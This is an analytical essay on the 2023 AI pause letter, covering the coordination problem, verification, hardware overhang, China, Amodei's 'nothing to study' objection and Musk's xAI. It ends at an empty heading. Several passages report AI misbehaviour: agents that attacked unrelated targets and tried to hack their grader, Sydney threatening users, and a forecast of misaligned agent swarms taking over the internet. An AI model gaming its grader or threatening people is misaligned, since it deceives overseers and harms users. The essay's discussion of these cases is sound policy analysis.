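GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, according to LifeArchitect's page *GPT-5*. That was almost 29 months after GPT-4 and more than 22 months after the proposed pause would have ended. Caution does not seem to have been the main reason for the wait. In March 2024 Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had "a lot of other important things to release first". Fortune (2025) wrote that by the end of 2024, several reports suggested OpenAI's new model was behind schedule and over budget. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 first, in February 2025, as The Verge had thought it might. Platformer described GPT-5 as a family of models, which replaced GPT-4o and other predecessors in ChatGPT.

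## The objection that a pause works only if everyone stops

Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind doubted that a company could achieve anything by stopping while its competitors carried on. A numerical compute threshold and a clear rule for ending the pause would have addressed most of Altman's criticism of the letter, but not this objection.

### What Pichai and Hassabis said

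Pichai answered the pause letter first, in his *Hard Fork* interview of 31 March 2023. *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he thought "the spirit of it is good" but didn't see how anyone could carry it out. When a host suggested that he could simply email his engineers, he replied, "But if others aren’t doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

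Pichai had a point about governments, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products can run into antitrust law, and a government order would protect them. But the letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, and Pichai did not endorse that part either. He told the hosts that AI needed regulation and mentioned the Asilomar conference as a good model. The Future of Life Institute used the same example in its FAQ. It supports the institute's case better than his, because the biologists had halted some of their experiments before any government ordered them to, though unlike the AI companies they were not competing for customers.

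Hassabis gave his reasons to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whose book about Hassabis and DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in March 2026, three years after the letter. "I didn’t sign because a six-month moratorium doesn’t help," Hassabis said (Mallaby, 2026). He asked who besides the signatories would have stopped, and who would have monitored them. In his view "you need the whole world to pause, including China".

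He also thought a pause could do harm, and asked Mallaby to imagine one that lasted ten years. Chips and data centres would keep improving, and by the end a talented programmer in his parents' garage would own a home computer as powerful as a data centre. Hassabis was describing a *hardware overhang*, in which computing power builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. He considered the present race "insane" as well, but saw some hope in it because "there are only a few leading actors, and we all know each other".

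He was looking back, so these may not be exactly the reasons he had in March 2023, but he had said similar things before the book came out. In June 2025 he told an audience in London that AI needed international cooperation and that this was "looking quite difficult", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

Hassabis mostly argued to Mallaby that a partial pause would be useless, and someone can accept that and still want a complete one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks that advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, also refused to sign the letter, because he thought it asked for far too little. He wanted governments to shut down the computers used for frontier training, and to be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that refused. Mallaby called this a roundabout endorsement of Hassabis's argument, but Yudkowsky shared only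 the premise and concluded that the world needed a much stronger pause. Of the reasons Hassabis gave, only hardware overhang is an argument against a pause that everyone joins.

### Two labs and one prize

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the company heads as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, a collective-action problem in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the other does. A hypothetical example with two labs shows how this works and what someone must believe to reject a joint pause.

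The two labs are competing for a prize worth 100, which they share equally if both race or both pause. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and leave each lab with a loss of 200. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, so each lab's expected payoff is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 0. If both pause and use the time for safety work, the risk falls to 10 per cent, and each lab's expected payoff is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25.

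If only one lab pauses, the other is still building the dangerous system, so the risk falls only slightly, to 19 per cent. The lab that races takes 90 of the prize and can expect 0.81 × 90 − 0.19 × 200 = 34.9. The lab that pauses takes 10 and can expect 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 200 = −29.9.

| Expected payoff to a lab | The other lab races | The other lab pauses |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 0 | 34.9 |
| It pauses | −29.9 | 25 |

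Racing is each lab's best move whether the other races or pauses. So both race and end up with 0, although a joint pause would have given them 25 each. They do this even though a catastrophe is four times as bad for them as half the prize is good. A lab that stopped alone would give up 29.9 to reduce the risk by one percentage point, which is roughly the position Pichai and Hassabis described.

The value of a joint pause depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the labs wasted the time, the risk would still be 20 per cent and a joint pause would be worth 0, the same as racing. If an overhang raised the risk to 25 per cent, a joint pause would be worth 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 200 = −12.5, and both labs would do better to race.

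Each objection to the letter therefore depends on a different belief about the risk after a joint pause. An executive who says only that stopping alone is futile may well think that a joint pause would halve the risk, in which case he should want one. An executive who says that nobody could have used the time has to put the risk after a joint pause at about 20 per cent, and one who calls a joint pause harmful has to put it higher.

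The example leaves out the benefits lost to delay, which matter to Hassabis, who hopes AI will help cure most diseases. But a joint pause that halved the risk would be worse than racing only if the delay destroyed more than half the value of the prize.

### What a signature would have meant

The pause letter asked for a verifiable pause by all key actors. In the example, this amounts to asking both labs to move together from 0 to 25, without requiring either to accept −29.9. So even if stopping alone is futile, that does not by itself justify refusing to sign.

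It was also odd for Hassabis to complain that only the signatories would have stopped, because he ran one of the three companies known to have been training or planning models that might have exceeded GPT-4. If he, Altman and Dario Amodei had all signed, the heads of all three would have been on the list. Each could cite the absence of the other two as a reason not to sign, which helped make the prediction that nobody would stop come true.

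A good reply to this is that endorsing a pause nobody can enforce puts pressure only on those who comply. If Hassabis had signed, reporters and his own staff would have kept asking why Google DeepMind was still training Gemini. Companies whose heads had not signed would not have faced such questions, and those whose heads had signed cynically could have ignored them. If the pressure had worked at all, it would have worked first on the most scrupulous lab, which would then have been pausing alone. The letter's wording made this worse because it called on all labs to stop immediately and did not say that a lab could wait until the others had agreed.

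I think a cautious executive could reasonably have refused to sign for this reason.

The objection does not explain why nobody offered a better-worded promise. Hassabis, for example, could have announced that Google DeepMind would stop if OpenAI and Anthropic verifiably did. In the example, a lab that makes such a promise gets 25 if the other lab accepts and 0 if it refuses. The lab therefore does no worse than it would by racing, as long as it can check that the other lab has stopped. Neither Hassabis nor Pichai seems to have made such an offer in 2023.

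### Whether anyone could have checked

In 2023, Hassabis's question about who would have monitored a pause had no good answer. The letter named no inspector, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so an inspector would not have known the limit. More than two years later, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) still described the computing infrastructure behind large training runs as largely unregulated in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power, but nobody had built it. One of them worked for the campaign group PauseAI, so the team was hardly neutral about whether a pause was possible.

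Compute is still the most promising thing to inspect, because a frontier training run needs so many chips and so much electricity. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* concluded nearly the opposite, that the scale of the infrastructure complicates monitoring. Both views are partly right. A huge data centre is hard to hide, but the chips that train a new model can also run a finished one for customers, which the pause letter allowed. Inspectors could not tell which a company was doing just by counting chips, so they would need access to its records or to the machines.

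The checks would not have to be perfect. In the example, a lab that secretly races while the other pauses gets 34.9 instead of the 25 it would get by pausing too. If the honest lab starts racing again as soon as it discovers the cheating, both get 0. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of immediate discovery reaches about 29 per cent. Slow discovery deters much less, because the cheat has already built up a lead.

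A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* cited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of the great powers' fleets. Britain exploited a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left. The commenter expected similar behaviour under an AI agreement, which is plausible. But Japan did not leave until the end of 1936, and the powers built very few battleships in the meantime, so the treaty held back a costly arms race for more than a decade even though several parties evaded its limits. The pause proposed in 2023 would have had to last only six months.

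### China

China was a weaker reason for refusing in 2023 than it later became. No Chinese company had released a model as capable as GPT-4 when the letter came out, and the pause would not have restricted a Chinese developer until it had caught up. The leading American and British labs could therefore have held back the world's most capable models for six months without China's agreement. Chinese developers might have narrowed the gap during that time, which would matter a great deal to someone who fears a Chinese lead. But that drawback does not establish Hassabis's claim that a pause without China would be no use at all. His claim is much more convincing for a ten-year pause.

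By 2026 the gap was smaller. That July, Axios reported that American labs and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would give the lead to China, where freely downloadable models were catching up. If those models were catching up, waiting has also made an agreement harder to reach, because a country far behind gains more from a halt by the leaders than one about to overtake them.

There is little public evidence of what the Chinese government would accept. The Star noted that China was among 58 countries that joined an appeal on AI at a Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain did not sign it. The appeal did not restrict training runs, so it shows only that China was willing to join a general declaration.

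Distrust is an obstacle on both sides. Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should restrict its adversaries' access to key technologies and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", as quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*. A Chinese official who read this might reasonably suspect that an American offer to pause was meant to preserve an American lead. When Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause in June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier.

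### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Hassabis's ten-year moratorium makes the overhang look far larger than it would have been after a six-month pause. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the growth of OpenAI's stock of computing power at about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the stock would be about 1.5 times as large after six months and about 2,700 times as large after ten years. Epoch AI expects growth to slow as bigger data centres take longer to build, so the ten-year figure is not a forecast. The six-month increase is modest, and smaller than one that happened without any pause. Epoch AI estimates that Google trained Gemini Ultra with about 2.5 times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

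The programmer in the garage is an unlikely threat even after ten years. If a home computer performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and its speed doubles every year, it would perform about 10¹⁷ a second after ten years. It would still need more than six years to match the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4. Better algorithms could shorten this a lot if research on them continued during the pause. A small company with a few hundred such machines is a more realistic worry, and it would support Hassabis's point about losing a race among people who know each other.

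The August 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that people who raise overhang risk often don't make their claim clear. Some mean that an overhang would make a pause harmful on balance, and others only that it would make a pause less helpful than it looks. Hassabis said that a pause "could actually have made things worse", which is the stronger claim and needs more evidence.

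Even with a large overhang, AI might never be more advanced on any given date than it would have been without a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a five-year ban followed by very rapid growth until capabilities return to their previous trend. The danger in that scenario is the speed of the growth, because developers and governments would face several years of progress within months and have little chance to learn from the models in between. The value of the pause then depends on whether five years of preparation is worth more than gradual experience with those models.

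The same post reviewed the history of other technologies and found no clear case of an overhang. This is only weak evidence against the worry. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* said there was probably no great historical analogue, since it would need an input like training compute that grew steadily until something outside the industry interrupted its growth.

People also disagree about whether chips would keep improving during a pause. The August 2023 essay cited that year's chip shortage as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause. If manufacturers were too cautious to meet demand during a boom, they might invest even less once their largest customers stopped training new models. But those customers would still need chips to run their existing products, so a pause limited to training might not reduce demand by much.

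A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculated that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times as fast as the last. Nvidia has released a new generation about every two years, so three years would include only one or two, for a gain of 4 or 16 times at the same rate of improvement. The fourfold figure was also for running finished models, and training may have sped up less.

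How a pause ends matters more than any of these figures. As AI Impacts observed, an overhang makes no difference if the compute limit is stable and nobody can evade it. Regulators who could enforce such a limit could also raise it in small steps, which would prevent developers from making a sudden jump. The 2023 letter had no rule for lifting the pause, so Hassabis had reason to worry that it would end abruptly.

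His worry about overhang is hard to reconcile with his prediction that only the signatories would stop. An overhang builds up only if nearly everyone stops. If only the signatories had stopped, their competitors would have used the new chips as they arrived, and there would have been no large unused stock at the end of the pause.

### Promises to stop if the others stop

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in support of Guido Reichstadter, who was already on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. According to *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked Hassabis to state publicly that Google DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Hassabis had not offered that kind of promise in 2023. The magazine Dazed quoted an open letter in which Trazzi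 specified companies "in the West and China". A promise in those words would not have required Google DeepMind to stop alone, so Hassabis's main objection to the pause letter would not have applied to it.

Hassabis gave an answer of sorts four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if every other big AI company in the world would join. "I think so," he said. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

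Nonzero remarked that this was easy to say, because nobody expected the other companies to agree any time soon. The answer did commit Hassabis to little, and it fell short of what Trazzi had asked for, since he said he would advocate a pause, not that his company would carry one out. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a belief that a joint pause would make matters worse. He may have changed his mind about overhang, or he may have thought a pause more useful in 2026, when he believed human-level AI was close, than in 2023. It's also possible that he wasn't thinking about chips when Chang asked.

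Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, chaired a separate session with Amodei and Hassabis. Hassabis expected human-level AI in five to ten years. Amodei thought it might take only one or two, and said he wished Hassabis were right. Minton Beddoes told him, "Well, you could just slow down." According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

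Amodei's solution was to stop selling advanced chips to China. The race would then be "a question of competition between me and Demis", and he was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work that out. His confidence is surprising, because the Western labs did not agree on a slowdown when the pause letter came out in spring 2023, and conditions then were closer to what he wanted. The United States had restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers were further behind than at the time of Davos. Amodei also left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, any of which could have undercut a deal between him and Hassabis.

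Near the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope for slower progress, and either Amodei or Hassabis answered, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer attributed the answer to Amodei, while the transcript in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026) attributes it to Hassabis. The discrepancy matters little because both men had already said that they would like more time.

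The protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) claimed that Hassabis's answer to Chang showed that "public pressure works", but there is no evidence that the hunger strike led Chang to ask the question. The group then demanded that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk each publicly promise that his company would halt frontier development if all its rivals credibly did the same, with outside auditors checking. It also said that Amodei had told the Davos audience he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. Gee's transcript of their joint session contains no such promise, so Amodei either made it elsewhere or never put it so strongly.

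On 21 March 2026, dozens of protesters marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, quoted Trazzi as saying that once everyone agreed on a conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this". Amodei wanted a means of enforcement before any agreement. There is a case for agreeing first, because governments are more likely to pay for inspectors if the companies have already said they would accept them. But promises alone would still leave each lab tempted to cheat. The group marched again in July with the same demand. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the demand for its "elegance".

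By then Anthropic had come close to making the promise. Its report of 4 June 2026, *When AI Builds Itself*, warned about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The company said it would slow down or pause only if other frontier labs verifiably did the same, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. Much like Hassabis, Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the lead would pass to whoever kept going. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that the company thought a real pause would need agreement among several well-resourced labs, rules for starting and ending it, and someone to oversee it. The pause letter had called for the agreement but included neither the rules nor an overseer.

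Some critics, including the Internet Governance Project in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), disputed that recursive self-improvement would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If they are right, racing carries little risk, and even a perfectly enforced pause would have little benefit.

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an answer to his own question about who would do the monitoring: an American standards body. It would see new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown between frontier labs if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. The body would have no power over developers in China, so Hassabis evidently thought by then that a slowdown could be worth having before the whole world agreed to it.

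## The objection that the time could not have been used

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that extra time in 2023 would have been of little use because the AI models of that year were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from. This objection would apply even to a pause that every developer joined and inspectors could check. He does not seem to have raised it publicly when the pause letter came out.

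### What Anthropic said in 2023

Anthropic said very little about the letter. On the day it reached the press, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, quoted a company spokesperson who found it "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to AI safety. The spokesperson took no position on a pause and pointed Kahn to an earlier Anthropic blog post.

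The post was probably Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the letter. In it, the company argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. But it also said that if safety turned out to be nearly impossible, Anthropic's role could include "halting AI progress in the meantime" while researchers worked on the problem. It did not think the systems of early 2023 were an imminent concern.

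Amodei testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter. In his opening statement he asked for safety tests that new models would have to pass before release, and did not mention a pause. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Senator Richard Blumenthal later said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", then asked which countries were America's closest competitors.

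In August, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that rising danger might lead companies or governments to "decisions not to scale as fast as we could", which Anthropic would support. He was less sympathetic on the Logan Bartlett podcast of 6 October, where he described stopping, either indefinitely or for a set period, as an extreme position that "doesn't make much sense to me either". This seems to be the closest he came to answering the letter that year, and by then the six months it had asked for were over.

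### The explanation Amodei gave in 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, manipulation or cheating. He compared research on their *alignment*, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

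His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Extra time makes AI safer only if researchers have something to study that teaches them about the dangers ahead.
2. The models of 2023 did not show the failures that matter most.
3. The models of 2026 do show them.
4. A pause in 2023 would therefore have achieved little, while slowing down is worth much more now.

In the earlier example with two labs, Amodei's view implies that a joint pause in 2023 would have left the risk at about 20 per cent, the same as if both labs had raced.

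The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 makes the third premise easy to accept. Amodei described agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Researchers in 2023 could imagine such behaviour, but they had no model that showed it, so they could not test a remedy.

He had also given an example of the problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In *debate*, a proposed safety method, two models argue against each other and a person judges which is right. Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote about the idea in 2018, but the models they tried it on could not argue coherently enough for a person to judge. Debate made little progress over the next five years because it needed better models.

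### What people could have done with six months

The first premise is too narrow, because the letter also called for new regulators, outside audits, liability rules, and public institutions to deal with the economic disruption. None of these required a model stronger than GPT-4.

Amodei himself told the senators that time was short. He expected that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks, while building up American chip production would take more like five to seven. He said of research on measuring the risks, "I'm worried about our ability to do this in time". Six months would not have closed a gap of several years, but since he was worried about running out of time, he could have used the extra months.

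By 2026 Anthropic accepted this. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, named "societal structures" among the things a pause would help, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei likewise welcomed more time for public deliberation. He could reply that legislators would have wasted the time in 2023, since they rarely act on a danger nobody has seen yet. That may be true, but it is a claim about politics, not about how informative the models were.

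Researchers also learned useful things from the models of the time. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had just spent six months, the length of the proposed pause, studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. They found that existing models could supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably, and the government officials they briefed found this disquieting. The study is one answer to Amodei's question about what anyone would have done with the time, though it doesn't contradict his comparison with bacteria, which was about alignment rather than misuse by people.

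Even in alignment, some methods still in use come from models no stronger than GPT-4:

- **Constitutional AI** trains a model to follow an explicit set of written principles. Anthropic published the method in December 2022, and in his September 2026 essay Amodei linked to the company's current constitution as part of its work on AI risks.
- **Mechanistic interpretability** tries to work out what computations happen inside a model. In March 2022 Anthropic researchers described a mechanism, which they had studied mostly in small models, that seems to explain much of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. In November 2026 Amodei still counted looking inside a model among the things that determine whether people keep control of it.

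The first example partly supports Amodei, because Anthropic said that Constitutional AI works only on large models. But large enough models already existed in March 2023, and researchers could have kept using them during the pause. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said interpretability was perhaps the one area where researchers had made a lot of progress without frontier models, although he added that strong models were starting to help there too.

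Anthropic had chosen to use time this way. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, according to *Core views on AI safety*, prioritized safety research over releasing it. The company also planned to deliberately train traits such as deception into small models to study those traits safely. Neither decision makes much sense if researchers can learn almost nothing from weak models.

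The models of 2023 sometimes misbehaved without being trained to. Amodei's best example that August was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened people. He said that developers were "not very good at controlling" the systems they already had. His second premise is therefore plausible for long, strategic deception by agents but wrong about alignment failures in general. Biologists similarly learned a great deal about how human genes work from bacteria, even though bacteria are useless for studying psychology.

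### Early and late pauses

Amodei's argument is more convincing as a claim about when to pause. If models become informative 36 months after the letter and dangerous 48 months after it, researchers have 12 months to study informative models before they become dangerous. If a six-month pause at the start delays both dates by six months, researchers still have 12 months, but a six-month pause in month 36 gives them 18.

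| | Informative models arrive | Dangerous models arrive | Time to study informative models | Time to build institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 36 | Month 48 | 12 months | 48 months |
| Six-month pause at the start | Month 42 | Month 54 | 12 months | 54 months |
| Six-month pause in month 36 | Month 36 | Month 54 | 18 months | 54 months |

If the world could pause only once, it should have waited, because regulators would gain six months either way but alignment researchers would gain only from a later pause.

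But a pause in 2023 would not necessarily have ruled out another in 2026, and it might have given companies and governments useful practice. Amodei himself had defended this kind of early caution. In 2019 OpenAI, where he then worked, initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that this fear now looked laughable, Amodei answered that the aim was "to establish a norm of being careful" when nobody knew what was dangerous, and compared it to the Asilomar conference. Patel had a point, though, because an unnecessary pause in 2023 might have led people to take later warnings less seriously.

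Waiting for informative models also requires somebody to build them. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. On that estimate, the time between a model researchers can learn from and one that could do enormous damage may be less than a year.

Amodei's argument also needs a rule for when to stop waiting, since in 2026 someone could say that the models of 2028 will be even more informative. He answers that current models already show serious failures. Waiting for such failures is a reasonable rule if they appear while they are still small. But his own company, Anthropic, warned in 2023 that they might not, because the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed.

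### Whether this was his reason in 2023

An explanation published three and a half years later is weak evidence of what Amodei thought when the letter came out. He wrote that a pause had made little sense, but he did not give this as his reason for not signing. He was also asking the industry to slow down, which gave him a motive to explain why he had not asked earlier. And by 2026 he knew what the models after GPT-4 had been like, whereas the people who signed the letter were worried about models that nobody had built.

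Part of the argument dates from 2023. Anthropic was already saying that safety researchers needed advanced models, and Amodei's example of debate makes the same point. But the company was then using the argument to justify building frontier models as valuable for safety research, which makes it awkward for him to say now that those models could teach researchers so little about alignment. He could answer that Anthropic had to keep up in order to have the informative models when they finally arrived. *Core views on AI safety* gives this answer some support, because it says the company's main concern was the safety of future models.

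He may have had simpler reasons in March 2023. Anthropic saw no imminent danger in existing systems, and it was about to raise money for a much larger model.

His statements after the objection no longer applied are better evidence. By September 2026 he thought extra time would be extremely valuable, but he still did not support a pause. If his main reason for opposing one had been the lack of anything to study, he should have supported one by then.

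### Still against a pause in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He supported pacing instead, and announced in the essay that Anthropic would delay its next training run. He rejected a pause on three grounds: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and AI can be built safely. He could have given all three in March 2023, so he would probably have opposed the letter even if the models of the time had been well worth studying.

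The danger from authoritarian states is an argument against a pause that those states do not join. A pause would delay the benefits of AI, but this does not show that the harm from delay would outweigh the reduction in risk. Amodei's case therefore depends mostly on his belief that developers can build AI safely, and on his claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The objection is fair, because people who want a pause doubt this claim.

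In 2026 Amodei added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise would take effect only after Anthropic had stopped believing that safe AI is possible, and he did not say what evidence would change the company's mind or who would judge it. Anthropic was more cautious in 2023, when it wrote that it should always assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

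The promise is also hard to reconcile with his fear of authoritarian states, since those states could continue if Anthropic stopped alone. A commenter on *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noticed a similar tension between *Core views on AI safety* and a later interview in which Amodei reportedly called a pause impossible. The 2023 post considered halting AI only if safety proved extremely difficult, so Amodei could oppose a pause now without contradicting it. But if a halt really is impossible, Anthropic has no workable plan for what to do if safety proves that difficult.

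The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote, in a passage he repeated in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). In this analogy, Amodei's argument about informative models is that the fog thins as the car nears the edge. If so, driving on slowly has some value only if the driver sees the edge in time to brake.

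The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The group argued that developers should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious. The two countries should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers should resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States also tried to slow China down.

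This plan partly answers Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, because it treats the pause as something the United States can reverse. Its serious drawback is the time it takes. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Nine months of talks could use up most or all of that lead, and a Chinese government that expected to catch up would have a reason to prolong them. On the other hand, if American companies had already stopped, Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss an offer as a trick to preserve America's lead.

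Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems help with the research, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two. That is still longer than the lead he described, so getting it would also require China to agree to slow down or to fall further behind.

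## Elon Musk signed the pause letter and started an AI company

Elon Musk is the only head of a leading American AI developer known to have signed the pause letter. When it reached the press on 29 March 2023, he ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, and for 20 days he had also been the sole director of an AI company that the public did not know about. His case is the best available test of whether signing showed a willingness to stop.

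### From the Nevada filing to Grok

Musk had worried about AI long before he started his own AI company. In 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research and helped to found OpenAI. He also had a grievance against OpenAI. After he sued the company, OpenAI (2025) alleged in its counterclaims that he had demanded sole control of a planned for-profit arm in 2017 and left after his co-founders refused. When investors later valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch," according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI*. He founded his own company a few months later.

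| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| By early March | Musk recruits two researchers from DeepMind |
| 9 March | X.AI is incorporated in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The pause letter, dated 22 March, reaches the press with Musk's signature |
| 11 April | Reporters learn that he has bought about 10,000 AI chips |
| 14 April | Reporters find the Nevada filing |
| 17 April | Musk says on Fox News that he will start a rival to OpenAI |
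| 16 June | He says he did not expect anyone to agree to the pause |
| 12 July | He publicly launches xAI |
| Early November | xAI announces its first chatbot, Grok |

The incorporation date comes from the state filing. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that the filing listed Musk as the only director and Jared Birchall, who manages his personal wealth, as secretary. Musk registered the company five days before GPT-4 came out, although OpenAI has portrayed it as his reaction to the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

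The evidence about the chips is weaker because it rests on unnamed sources who spoke to Business Insider. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* reported their claim that the chips were for one of Twitter's two remaining data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk buys 10,000 GPUs for Twitter AI project* put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars and said it was unclear whether Musk or Twitter had paid. According to iPhone in Canada's *Elon Musk Purchases 10,000 GPUs for AI Project at Twitter, Says Report* (2023), the project was an early-stage language model that could learn from Twitter's data. The same article identified the two DeepMind recruits as Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss, who both co-founded xAI.

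Musk presented the company as a safety project. A week after the launch, Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* that Musk said its purpose was to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction. He had argued on Fox News in April that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, because they are an interesting part of it. This argument is weak because scientists often destroy the things they find interesting.

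### What the pause would have cost him

Founding xAI did not breach the pause letter, which only asked developers not to train models more powerful than GPT-4. In xAI's own tests, its first main model, Grok-1, beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but fell short of GPT-4, so Musk could have followed the letter and still announced Grok when he did. Several reporters nonetheless treated the new company as a breach. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* noted that he had founded it "despite" calling for a pause, and iPhone in Canada described the letter as urging a halt to AI training across the industry.

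The reported chips probably could not have taken Musk past the GPT-4 threshold during a six-month pause either. If each chip performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 of them would have needed about 230 days for the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4. A training run that began the day the letter reached the press would have passed that total in mid-November, about a month and a half after a pause starting the same day would have ended. Nvidia's newest chips could have done it several times faster, but the reported cost was less than $10,000 a chip, which suggests an older generation.

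Signing the letter in 2023 was not much of a test for Musk, because he was not yet able to do the work it proposed to pause. The pause would have delayed him only if it had lasted until he caught up.

OpenAI was harsher in its counterclaims, alleging that the moratorium would have served "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". This is hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 before mid-November, although a longer pause could have stalled the company.

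OpenAI's point about motive is harder to dismiss. If Musk signed the early version of the letter that listed GPT-5 as already in training, he had reason to think the pause would stop his main rival's next model, even though it would not have done so.

### A warning or a tactic

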